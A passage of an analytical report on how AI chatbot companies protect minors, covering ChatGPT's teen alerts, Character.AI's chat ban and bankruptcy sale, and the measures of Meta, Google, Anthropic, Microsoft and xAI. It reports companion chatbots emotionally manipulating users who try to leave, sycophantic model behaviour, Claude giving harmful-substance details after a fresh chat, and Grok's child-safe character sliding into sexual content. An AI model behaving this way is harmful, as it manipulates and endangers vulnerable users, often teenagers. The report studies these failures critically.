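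ABC News reports that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, though the institute says it has full editorial independence. This funding gives Common Sense Media a reason to be lenient, which makes a harsh verdict more believable. But it also campaigns on children's technology, and a verdict of "unacceptable risk" attracts more attention than a mixed one. The results for individual features are therefore more useful than the overall rating.

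### How many teenagers an alert could help

Parental alerts may be the most valuable of OpenAI's features, because they bring in someone who can intervene. Their benefit depends on the product of coverage, detection and change in behaviour, the three shares described in the first section. A teenager is covered only if OpenAI first recognises them as a teenager and a parent then links to the account.

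| Share | Available evidence | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers whom OpenAI recognises as teenagers | Adult-registered test accounts never switched to the teen version | Unknown |
| Of these, teenagers with a linked parent | OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families", without a number | Unknown |
| Risky moments on linked accounts that lead to an alert | None on more than a dozen new test accounts; some on accounts with weeks of history | Unknown, perhaps low for new accounts |
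| Alerts that lead to helpful action in time | No figure from OpenAI or the testers | Unknown |

Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, published by the institute on launch day, already listed the first three of these as open questions, along with how long an alert takes to reach a parent.

The tests give a rough upper limit on the detection rate for new accounts. If the system caught a share *d* of such conversations, the chance of no alerts on 12 accounts would be (1 − *d*)¹². This chance falls below 5% once *d* exceeds about 22%, so a much higher detection rate is hard to reconcile with the result. But the calculation assumes that the alerts were active on all 12 accounts. If they were active on only six, the limit rises to about 39%, and if OpenAI is right that most of the testing ended too early, the limit may be higher still.

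The other shares can only be assumed. Suppose the system caught half of all risky moments on linked accounts, and half of the alerts led to something helpful. Alerts would then help in a quarter of those moments. If a tenth of teenagers had a linked parent, and those teenagers were as likely as others to have risky moments, alerts would help in 2.5% of all teenagers' risky moments. OpenAI could double that figure by detecting every risky moment on linked accounts, or multiply it by five by getting half of teenagers linked.

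OpenAI therefore probably has the most to gain from getting more parents and teenagers to link accounts. Torney and Radesky write that parental controls on social media don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. OpenAI can't link accounts by default, since it doesn't know who a teenager's parents are, but it can choose when to ask. At bet365, new customers were far more likely than existing ones to set a deposit limit. OpenAI could similarly ask every new teenage user to invite a parent before the first chat, and report how many do.

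The alerts would still have some value if coverage were low. Even 2.5% could mean many teenagers at ChatGPT's scale, and a timely warning may matter a great deal to the family that receives it.

### Minutes and daily visits

OpenAI's claim that it doesn't try to maximise the time people spend is hard to check from outside, but reporting on its internal targets gives some idea of its aims. In November 2025 *The New York Times* reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had sent staff an urgent message in October about competitive pressure. He said the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One of the accompanying goals was to raise the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

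The newspaper also described OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025. In tests, people who used that version were more likely to come back every day. Staff who assessed the model's behaviour thought something was wrong with it, but OpenAI released it anyway and withdrew it within days.

Neither report contradicts OpenAI's claim about time. Someone who chats for five minutes every day spends as much time on ChatGPT as someone who chats for 35 minutes every Sunday, but counts as a daily user seven times as often. A company can sincerely not care how long people use its product and still strongly want them to return the next day. This is normal, and customers often return because the product is useful.

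OpenAI was trying to raise its number of daily users. A break reminder that ends a teenager's session at 10 p.m. doesn't lower that number, because the teenager has already used ChatGPT that day and can return the next. Reminders therefore hardly interfere with OpenAI's goal, which makes them weak evidence of commitment even if they work well.

Making ChatGPT less like a friend could cost OpenAI much more than the reminders do, if Turley was right that users were not connecting with the safer version. That makes OpenAI's rules against emotional dependence a better sign of its intentions than the reminders, provided that ChatGPT follows them. The institute found that ChatGPT still talks like a friend when teenagers treat it like a person. Torney and Radesky also point out that teenagers can choose a "friendly" style and turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm.

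The failure may be technical, since it is hard to train a model to be kind to an unhappy 14-year-old without sounding like a friend. The warmth settings are easier to judge, because OpenAI chose to offer them to teenagers and could remove them.

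## Character.AI and the end of open-ended chat for minors

OpenAI restricted what ChatGPT says to teenagers but let them keep chatting. Character.AI, a much smaller company that sells role-play and companionship, went further and stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. Less than a year later, it filed for bankruptcy. This is a rare case in which the future of a strict voluntary measure depends on a buyer.

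Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users chat with "characters", many of them created by other users, that play celebrities, cartoon figures, lovers or therapists. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), from a state lawsuit against the company, quotes a 2023 interview in which co-founder Noam Shazeer said he wanted to "launch as fast as we can".

### From an hourly notice to a ban

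In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, and other families soon sued too (Egypt Independent, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides*, 2026). That December the company announced a notice that would tell users when they had spent an hour on the platform. In March 2025 it added a weekly email for parents, listing how long their child had spent on the platform and with which characters, but not the content of the chats. Senate Democrats' inquiry into companion apps became public only in April, so the lawsuits more likely prompted both steps.

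Neither step restricted the chats. Users could keep chatting after the notice, and parents got the email only if their child provided an address. A parent who learned that a 14-year-old was spending three hours a day with one character still had to persuade the child to stop.

Pressure on Character.AI grew in September 2025, when more families sued and the FTC demanded information from it and other chatbot companies about how they protected minors. Disney told the company to remove Disney characters, alleging that some of its chatbots were "sexually exploitive". On 28 October, two senators introduced a bill to bar minors from companion chatbots. The next day, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by late November.

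Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that the company called these "extraordinary steps" that were in many respects "more conservative than our peers". The comparison was fair, because a ban does not rely on a teenager's willingness to stop and it removes the activity at the centre of the lawsuits. But after a year of lawsuits and with a bill in the Senate, a company that cared only about its legal position might have done the same.

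### What the company gave up

In 2025 Character.AI said that less than a tenth of its users were under 18. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state attorneys general gave the bankruptcy court similar figures. Citing Kentucky's complaint, they said the company's own records showed more than 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025. More than 2.1 million of these, or about 10%, had a declared age under 18. These shares don't measure how much minors used the product, because a teenager who chats every evening counts the same as an adult who signed up once and never returned.

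The ban may have saved the company money. According to court papers, the company spent about $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month. If minors accounted for a tenth of both, losing them would have reduced revenue by about $530,000 a month and saved up to $1 million in computing. The saving would be smaller in practice, because some computing is used to train models rather than answer users, and minors could still use other features. But it would still have covered the lost revenue if just over half of the computing bill varied with use.

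This weakens the ban as a costly signal, but the ban still had a cost. Character.AI had raised $150 million in 2023 at a $1 billion valuation, and investors pay such prices because they expect growth. Turning away a tenth of its users, perhaps including some of the most devoted, made that growth harder to promise.

Use of Character.AI fell after it ended open-ended chat for minors. The company had more than 20 million monthly users in September 2025, according to Kentucky's complaint. By October 2026 it had 12 million, according to a government filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). The two counts may use different methods, but if they are comparable, use fell by about 40%. Losing every user who had declared themselves a minor would explain only about a quarter of that drop.

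The company had also changed the product for adults. The technology site 404 Media reported that Character.AI had filled the app with advertisements, tightened its content filters and replaced models that users liked. One user called the new model "lobotomized". The company had introduced age verification too, which 404 Media described as invasive. Any adults who left rather than prove their age count as users lost because of the ban, but the monthly totals don't distinguish them from people who left because of the advertisements.

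### How well the age checks worked

In January 2026, about six weeks after the ban took effect, the Kentucky Attorney General alleged that children could still easily reach open-ended chat by entering a false birth date. The company had said it was using age assurance, meaning checks beyond asking for a birth date. In October, the other states joined Kentucky in telling the bankruptcy court that minors could get around the ban.

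These allegations come from the company's opponents and don't show how many children got past the age checks. Kentucky also made its claim early, possibly before the company had finished introducing the checks. A fairer test would resemble the FTC's undercover visits to game shops. Testers could register 100 accounts with adult birth dates, chat as 14-year-olds would, and count how many accounts lost access within a week.

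The states argue that Character.AI probably classified many minors as adults between 2022 and 2025. Another 2.1 million users declared themselves minors. If a third of the minors who opened American accounts had claimed to be adults, the total would be about 3.2 million, and the ban would miss more than a million accounts unless the age checks caught them.

Minors also kept access to Stories, a feature in which a user sets up a scenario and the software writes what happens between the characters. Kentucky alleges that some of these stories depict explicit relationships and violence. If so, the content filtering failed. But Stories is less likely than open-ended chat to cause the dependence described in the Garcia lawsuit, because users read about the characters rather than confide in them.

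### What the chatbots said when users tried to leave

The hourly notice encouraged users to think about stopping, but some of the chatbots pressed them to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six popular companion apps responded to a goodbye. They had another AI model, GPT-4o, play the user and send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" after four exchanges of small talk. They collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app, and two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

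Researchers classified 59% of PolyBuzz's replies as manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a legally stated social purpose, and unlike the others it sold no premium extras at the time.

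The researchers tested whether such replies work by running an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, chose a farewell and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or continue chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Type of reply | Part of the wording | Average time before leaving | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
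| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care" | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint of something to come | "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Physical restraint | "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Neediness | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

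All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. The hint worked mainly through curiosity, while the others often provoked annoyed or polite responses. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave.

The effect on total use is probably small. On average, people stayed about 44 seconds longer after the five manipulative replies than after the neutral one. If about one farewell in four on Character.AI received a manipulative reply, the average farewell would take about 12 seconds longer. In three sets of chats that the researchers checked, only 12% to 23% included a farewell. By comparison, Character.AI's customers typically spent two hours a day on the platform, according to the filing that Smalley describes.

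These results may understate the danger to some users. The participants were 42 years old on average and had talked to Jessie for 15 minutes. A lonely 15-year-old who has talked to the same character for months may find it much harder to ignore a plea not to leave.

The audit does not prove that anyone at Character.AI wanted the chatbots to pressure users to stay. The researchers tested popular characters, and a model playing a jealous boyfriend may grab the user's arm because such characters do so in fiction. But the company could have run the same test and trained its models to accept a goodbye, and Flourish's result suggests that this is possible. Doing so might even have been good for business, because De Freitas and colleagues found in a final experiment that manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it.

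The company has less of an excuse for its account deletion page than for a needy goodbye, which a chatbot can improvise, because the page's automatic pop-up is part of the product's design. According to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, University of British Columbia researchers found that the pop-up warned people trying to delete their Character.AI accounts that they would lose "the love we shared" and "the memories we have together".

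The same researchers studied 334 Reddit posts by people who thought they were or might be addicted to chatbots. One person wrote that they kept deleting an app and always downloaded it again. Such posts can't show how common the problem is, because people without it rarely write them, but they do suggest that some of the people who saw the pop-up were trying to break a habit that was harming them. TikTok at least suggested a time limit to users who were leaving because they used the app too much.

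### Why the ban does not explain the bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The company blamed its high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" in a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

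At least seven families had sued the company. In January 2026 it agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's. Kentucky sued the same week, so the ban had not ended the company's disputes with regulators. Several other states had investigated the company and tried unsuccessfully to agree terms with it.

But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company also told the court its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems. The figures support this. Before salaries and legal fees, computing cost about $4.7 million more per month than the company earned in its best month. The ban took effect only in the last weeks of 2025, so it can't have caused most of that year's losses. Even if minors had brought in a fifth of revenue, twice their share of accounts, losing them would have cost about $1.1 million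 a month. The company also had to compete with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

Other chatbot companies therefore can't reasonably cite Character.AI's failure as proof that protecting minors ruins a business. The ban may still have hurt the company, because Character.AI was shrinking and found no new investors, while a growing company might have found some.

The bankruptcy also shows that lawsuits are a limited source of commitment. A company can't lose more than it has, and Character.AI listed assets of between $50 million and $100 million. A threat of $1 billion in damages would give such a company little more reason to be careful than a threat of $100 million, whereas Meta has enough assets for the larger threat to matter more.

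### What a buyer has to keep

A company's owners can end a voluntary policy whenever they want. Karandeep Anand, the chief executive at the time of the ban, had joined Character.AI in 2025 to help improve its reputation on safety. He left for Disney a month before the company filed for bankruptcy. Two days after the filing, a coalition of 40 attorneys general warned the court that the restriction on minors "could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser".

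According to Bot Mutiny, the states listed nine conditions for any buyer. The buyer would have to keep restrictions on minors' open-ended chats, check ages by more than a declared birth date, remove characters that posed as doctors, therapists or lawyers, and provide safeguards for users in crisis. The states also wanted all users to have a chance to delete their data before a sale, and they wanted limits on using chats to train AI models. The other conditions covered a privacy programme, opt-outs from advertising and an end to misleading claims.

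In November the company published a standard contract for buyers of the app. In *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, Rijo (2026) found that the contract included none of the attorneys general's nine conditions. The conditions could still become binding if the judge wrote them into the order approving the sale.

The company also proposed to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). In general, the buyer in such a sale doesn't inherit the seller's debts, and people with claims against the seller must seek payment from the proceeds. Without these terms, few buyers would want a company facing lawsuits of unknown size. But the new owner would also start without the liabilities that may have pushed the old one towards the ban. The new owner would still have to obey the law, and more than 40 attorneys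 general would be watching, so bringing back open-ended chat for minors would be risky.

### The chats as an asset

Character.AI's records include conversations about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, some of them with characters that claimed to be therapists. The sale also covers the risk scores the company gave to users whose chats it had flagged, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). A safety system that detects distress therefore also creates a record of who was distressed, which a buyer can acquire.

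Users had some reason to expect otherwise. The privacy policy said the company did not sell personal information "for monetary consideration". When users asked whether their conversations were private, the chatbot told them it would not share anything without their explicit permission. But the policy also allowed the company to transfer personal data if someone bought the business. The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous". It also noted that the company had updated the policy in July 2026, while already looking for a buyer.

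Many of the records belong to people who no longer use the app. The company had more than 21 million American accounts but 12 million monthly users worldwide, so at least 9 million of those accounts were inactive in a typical month. The chats of anyone who stayed because of the pop-up about "the love we shared" also remained on the company's servers.

At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Keeping Kids Safe* that the ombudsman is Lucy Thompson, a data privacy expert. She advises the court on how a sale would affect users' privacy, but the judge makes the decision.

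The leading bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI selected it. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge insisted on disclosure. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, put the opening bid at $10 million. By then 42 attorneys general were opposing the sale, arguing that nothing in the deal would require the buyer to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. A privacy analyst quoted by Smalley thought that the old policy would bind the buyer, but that the buyer could change its practices if users consented, perhaps in return for an incentive.

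Smirks and Pangs won the auction. Character.AI valued the winning bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration in its 2 December announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will separately pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's technology and other intellectual property.

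Character.AI objected to calling the deal a sale of data. It said that the buyer would keep running the platform, and that accounts and chat histories had to move with it so that users could continue. This is reasonable, since many users would be upset to lose years of conversations. The company also said that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. That is a real concession to the states, which had complained that the sale covered more than 2.1 million minors' accounts. But the exclusion, like the ban, covers only users the company has identified as minors.

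The company added that Smirks and Pangs was committed to maintaining its "high safety and privacy standards", but did not mention the ban on open-ended chat for minors. The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete them at the end of the month. If the judge makes the ban a condition of the sale, it will no longer be voluntary, and the new owner will have to keep it.

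## The choices of Meta, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI

Two months after Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, Meta announced what it called a pause in teenagers' access to its AI characters. Google made versions of its chatbot for children, Anthropic admits only adults, Microsoft has ruled out erotic chat, and xAI sells flirtatious companions. How each company makes money explains some of these differences. Public pressure can't explain them, because all five companies had seen the same lawsuits and headlines.

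### Meta's characters and the parents' dashboard

Meta offers a general assistant, Meta AI, in its social apps and in a separate app, as well as AI characters, which are chatbots with distinct personalities. In July 2025 Business Insider reported, based on leaked documents, that Meta was training customisable chatbots to message users first to bring them back. A bot could do this only within 14 days of a conversation in which the user had sent at least five messages, and it would stop if the user didn't answer. These are real limits, but a message meant to bring users back has the opposite purpose to a break reminder.

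A month later, Reuters disclosed internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to Fortune (2025), a spokesperson said that the examples Reuters quoted were inaccurate and that Meta had since removed them. Even if the examples misstated Meta's intended policy, they had been in its guidelines. eWeek's *Meta Rolls Out New AI Parental Controls* reports that the disclosure prompted Meta to overhaul its AI safety policies.

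In October 2025, the heads of Instagram and of Meta's AI work announced that parents would be able to switch off their teenager's chats with AI characters or block particular ones (Mosseri and Wang, 2025, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*). On 23 January 2026, before these controls were ready, Meta said it would remove the characters for all teenagers worldwide while it built a new version. The pause applies to anyone who has given a teenage birthday and to people who say they are adults but whom Meta's age prediction software flags as possibly younger. Meta's page still described the pause in July 2026.

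The pause covers far more teenagers than the planned control would have. Suppose parents supervise 10% of teenagers' accounts and half of them switch the characters off. The control would then remove the characters for 5% of teenagers. If Meta recognises 80% of teenagers as teenagers, the pause removes them for 80%. (These figures are invented.)

Fortune (2026) reported that Meta disclosed the pause in an update to the October post, days before a New Mexico trial over claims that it had exposed children to sexual exploitation. A company that wanted only good publicity would have announced the pause more prominently, though Meta's lawyers could still cite it in court. The trial ended in a $375 million verdict against Meta. Meta has said from the start that the characters will return, so the pause is weak evidence of what it will offer teenagers in a few years.

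Parents can't turn off Meta's AI assistant for their teenagers. Since April 2026, a dashboard has shown supervising parents which topics their teenager asked it about in the past week, according to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026). Parents can see "mental health", for example, but not the messages or replies, so they can't tell whether their teenager was writing a school essay or in crisis. Seeing the topic does give them a reason to ask. At first the dashboard covered only the assistant inside Facebook, Messenger and Instagram. Meta extended it to the separate Meta AI app in October, according to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026). Until then, a teenager could keep a topic off the dashboard by asking about it in that app.

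In July 2026 Meta added parental alerts about suicide and self-harm. They work much like OpenAI's, including the human review. ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) reports that Meta promised to "err on the side of caution" when a teenager's intent is unclear, and that it is building a way to contact first responders.

The alerts reach only parents who use supervision. Meta said in April that the number of American teenagers enrolled had more than doubled in a year, but it gave no total. The share of teenagers enrolled could have risen from 2% to 5%, for example, or from 20% to 50%.

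Common Sense Media, whose institute also tested ChatGPT for Teens, had earlier found that Meta AI's safety systems failed when teenagers were most vulnerable and that the chatbot took part in planning dangerous activities. The tests predate Meta's pause and alerts, so they are better evidence of why Meta needed those features than of how well they work. Some of Meta's later steps may not be voluntary. Its August 2026 settlements with the states require numerous changes to Facebook and Instagram, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

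### Google's switch and what it leaves on

Google offers one version of its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 and another to teenagers. Common Sense Media's *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated both "High Risk" and described them as adult versions with some extra safety features. A filtered adult chatbot could still be safe, but Common Sense Media's *Gemini with Teen Protections* (2025) makes the more serious complaint that the teen version lacked mental health support and protected teenagers inconsistently when they most needed it. Google has replaced the underlying models since these September 2025 ratings.

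Schools and parents can turn Gemini off, but they can't turn off the AI answers in Google Search. A parent who has disabled Gemini may reasonably think their child no longer gets answers from Google's AI. In July 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) reported that the AI answers in Search repeatedly missed signs of children in crisis, and gave the feature its lowest rating, "unacceptable".

Meta and Google both let parents switch off the product that resembles a companion, but not the AI built into services that children use anyway. A fair argument for this choice is that a child is less likely to grow attached to a search page than to a character. But a child in distress may well type the problem into a search box, and then the quality of the answer matters more than the risk of attachment.

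OpenAI, a rival of Google, helps to fund Common Sense Media. But Common Sense Media gave both Google and ChatGPT for Teens its lowest rating, so favouritism is unlikely to explain Google's rating.

### Anthropic's adults-only rule

Anthropic does not offer a teen mode because it requires users of its chatbot, Claude, to be at least 18. In December 2025 Anthropic explained how it enforces the age limit. Users confirm that they are adults when they open an account. If someone later gives an age under 18 in a conversation, software flags the account for review, and Anthropic disables it after confirming that the user is a minor.

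Common Sense Media's *Claude*, an assessment from March 2026, tested Anthropic's minimum age of 18 with accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds. Claude often asked about age before discussing sensitive subjects, and it treated testers as teenagers if they dodged the question. But it kept talking to them after they had given substantial evidence of being under 18. Anthropic's review of the accounts may have been slow. If not, this is the gap between policy and practice that Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

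Anthropic has since strengthened its checks. In April 2026 it said it would ask some users for a government ID and a live selfie, according to Gizmodo. It also blocks mobile users whom an app store has identified as under 18. Some American states now require app stores to verify ages and share the result with developers, so Anthropic enforces its voluntary rule partly with data collected under those laws.

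The rule covers only Anthropic's own consumer products. Other organisations can build products for minors on its models, and Anthropic tells them to add safeguards such as age verification. A 14-year-old may therefore be talking to Claude under another name, with protections that depend largely on the company that built the app.

### What Anthropic's tests measured

Anthropic's December post also described a crisis banner that offers a helpline or a chat with a trained professional when software detects signs of suicidal thoughts. The post included test results for three new models, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The table compares two of them with the older Opus 4.1.

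| Share of appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message showing clear risk of suicide or self-harm | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Longer conversation about suicide or self-harm | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing a real crisis conversation begun by an older model | 36% | 73% | 91% |
| Correcting sycophancy in a real conversation begun by an older model | – | 16.5% | 10% |

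Anthropic's old model scored nearly perfectly on single messages but failed in 44% of the longer conversations, which are more like the ones in the lawsuits against other companies. Anthropic published both results, although publishing only the first would have hidden these failures. The new models did much better, but Opus 4.5 still responded badly in about one scenario in seven.

The last row concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A sycophantic chatbot can endanger someone who is losing touch with reality by agreeing with their delusions. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of these conversations. Some of the others may have needed no correction, because Anthropic did not select conversations in which the older model had answered badly. But Anthropic still concluded that there was much room for improvement. Haiku 4.5 scored 37%, and Anthropic attributed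 the difference to training that made Haiku more willing to disagree, sometimes more than users could find reasonable. A company that makes its chatbot more pleasant may therefore also make it more sycophantic.

In a separate test, one AI model played a user over dozens of exchanges and another graded the replies. The new models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1. Anthropic published these scores only relative to one another, so readers can't tell how often each model was sycophantic. But it released the testing tool, which lets outsiders run the comparison.

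Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a score of 10%, as OpenAI does for publishing its estimates of users in distress. But Anthropic wrote and graded these tests itself, and each examined a single conversation. When Common Sense Media's testers showed signs of suicidal thoughts, Claude gave them crisis resources, refused to provide information about harmful substances and held firm when they pushed back. They then opened a new chat, asked again and got detailed answers. Tests of single conversations can't detect this failure, so a model could have it and still score 100% on every row of the table.

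According to The Decoder, Anthropic also analyzed about 1.5 million real conversations from one week in December 2025 to find cases where Claude could weaken people's own judgment, for example by confirming that a user's partner was manipulative without asking any questions. This kind of research can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but so far only the company can do it.

### Erotic chat at xAI and Microsoft

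xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, introduced companions for its chatbot Grok in July 2025. They include Ani, a flirtatious anime character, and Rudi, a red panda with a "good" and a "bad" version. Grok's terms set a minimum age of 13 and require a parent's permission up to 17.

Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026) describes the protections that testers found between November 2025 and January 2026. Users who gave an age under 18 in the mobile app got a restricted chat mode, children's stories and trivia, and, among the companions, only the "good" Rudi. The app didn't verify that age, and the website didn't ask for one. In long conversations, the "good" Rudi began answering in the adult companions' voices and giving teenagers access to sexual content.

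Other features encouraged people to keep chatting. Users could unlock clothing for a companion by keeping up a "streak" and raise their relationship level by spending time with it. The app also sent notifications inviting them to continue sexual scenarios. A company has to design features like these, so they can't be an accident of role-play. xAI may have changed some of them since January 2026.

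Grok's overall rating, "unacceptable", is the same one ChatGPT for Teens received nine months later. Parents who see only the rating would miss that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play with teenagers, while Grok's adult companions were designed for explicit sexual role-play.

In October 2025, shortly after OpenAI said it would allow erotica for verified adults, the head of Microsoft's AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, said Microsoft would not offer it. Nothing compels Microsoft to keep this promise, but it is unusually easy to check, because anyone with an account can test whether the chatbot refuses.

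Microsoft's later and longer statement is harder to use as evidence. In September 2026 it published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes the code as an effort to ensure that humans keep meaningful control over superintelligence, which is a different problem from protecting a lonely user who chats all night. The code is also meant to guide development only from 2027, so it isn't yet evidence of how Microsoft's products treat people. Microsoft does recognise the more immediate problem, since its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) lists people's use of chatbots for support among the year's main trends.

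### What an hour less costs

The same wellbeing feature can cost one company money and save another money. In an invented example, a feature leads someone to chat for ten hours less each month, and each hour of chat costs the company 4 cents in computing. The company saves 40 cents a month, but the revenue it loses depends on how it charges.

| Source of revenue | Revenue lost per month | Net effect |
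|---|---|---|
| Advertising worth 10 cents an hour | $1.00 | −$0.60 |
| Business customer that pays 6 cents an hour | $0.60 | −$0.20 |
| $20 subscription to a general assistant; chance of cancelling rises by 1 percentage point | $0.20 | +$0.20 |
| $20 subscription to a companion; chance of cancelling rises by 10 points | $2.00 | −$1.60 |

Someone who pays a flat fee for help with spreadsheets may not mind finishing sooner, but someone who pays the same fee for an AI companion is paying for the relationship and may cancel if the app keeps cutting conversations short. xAI includes additional companion features in its paid plans, according to Common Sense Media, so a strict time limit would weaken something it sells.

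Meta and Google earn most of their money from advertising, so they gain when users give their products more time and attention, though an hour with a chatbot may bring in much less than an hour of video. Anthropic and Microsoft depend more on business customers. An employer wants its workers' tasks finished, and a consumer feature such as a crisis banner hardly affects what the employer pays. But a business customer can also be a companion app that pays the model's supplier for each message, in which case the supplier profits from long chats without running the app.

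Business models don't predict every choice. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, yet it removed its AI characters for all the teenagers it could identify. Perhaps those chats earned little, or the expected cost of lawsuits exceeded their revenue.

Anthropic's adults-only rule probably cost it little revenue, because relatively few teenagers say they use Claude. Microsoft's refusal to offer erotic chat may even have helped it with corporate customers, who would not want their software supplier in the news for it. Under the signalling model, a company that cared nothing for its users could have taken either step, so we can infer little about intent from either. But that is not evidence of bad faith, because a company's leaders may have chosen to serve businesses partly because they disliked what the companion market would reward. Promises that cost little also help users, since the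 company has little reason to break them later.

### Promises to the White House

The best evidence of how well AI companies keep promises that nobody enforces comes from a separate set of eight voluntary commitments, which the White House obtained from 15 companies in 2023. They covered matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Apple joined in 2024. Of the five companies compared here, only xAI did not sign.

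In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each company, two researchers independently looked for evidence the company had published by the end of 2024 that it had done what each indicator described. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues.

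The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Meta scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. Wang and colleagues did not measure wellbeing features. Their closest indicator was whether a company took steps to "protect children", which they considered too vague to judge well. Meta got the point for working with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

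The scores may be too low, because a company that kept a promise without publishing evidence got no credit. This matters most for security, where secrecy can be sensible. The scores may also be too high as a measure of what the commitments achieved, because a company got the point even if it would have done the same thing anyway. Evaluators of Britain's food and alcohol pledges faced the same problem, known as additionality. Some companies also got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound even though they made neither.

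The results for individual promises fit the argument about cost fairly well. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also good marketing. Only two had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and only two, not including the top scorer, OpenAI, could show that they gave their trust and safety teams real power. But cost can't be the whole explanation, because none of the companies earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, even though that would have been cheap.

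A high score at the end of 2024 also doesn't guarantee that a company will keep other promises when doing so would put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic had promised not to train models above a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. In early 2026 it replaced this with softer commitments, including one to match its competitors' safety efforts. It argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. Common Sense Media called this reasonable but added that any company that wanted to move faster could make the same argument. A chatbot company could also use it to justify dropping a time limit for teenagers if its rivals had none.

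## When regulators stepped in on chatbots

If a law imposes the same time limit on every company, no company can drop its limit on the grounds that its rivals have none. Some companies might welcome such a law for that reason. Others would rather do a little voluntarily and hope that lawmakers then decide not to regulate them.

### Doing just enough to avoid a law

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett note that political action is expensive for the people who would benefit from it, because they have to organise, raise money and persuade legislators. A company can therefore pre-empt a law without giving its critics everything they want, as long as it does enough that the rest isn't worth campaigning for.

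In a simplified version of this argument, a strict chatbot law would be worth *V* to parents, a successful campaign for it would cost them *F*, and the company's voluntary measure is worth *s*. Parents campaign only if

*V* − *s* > *F*.

If the law would be worth $10 million and the campaign would cost $4 million, a voluntary measure worth $6 million is enough to prevent the campaign.

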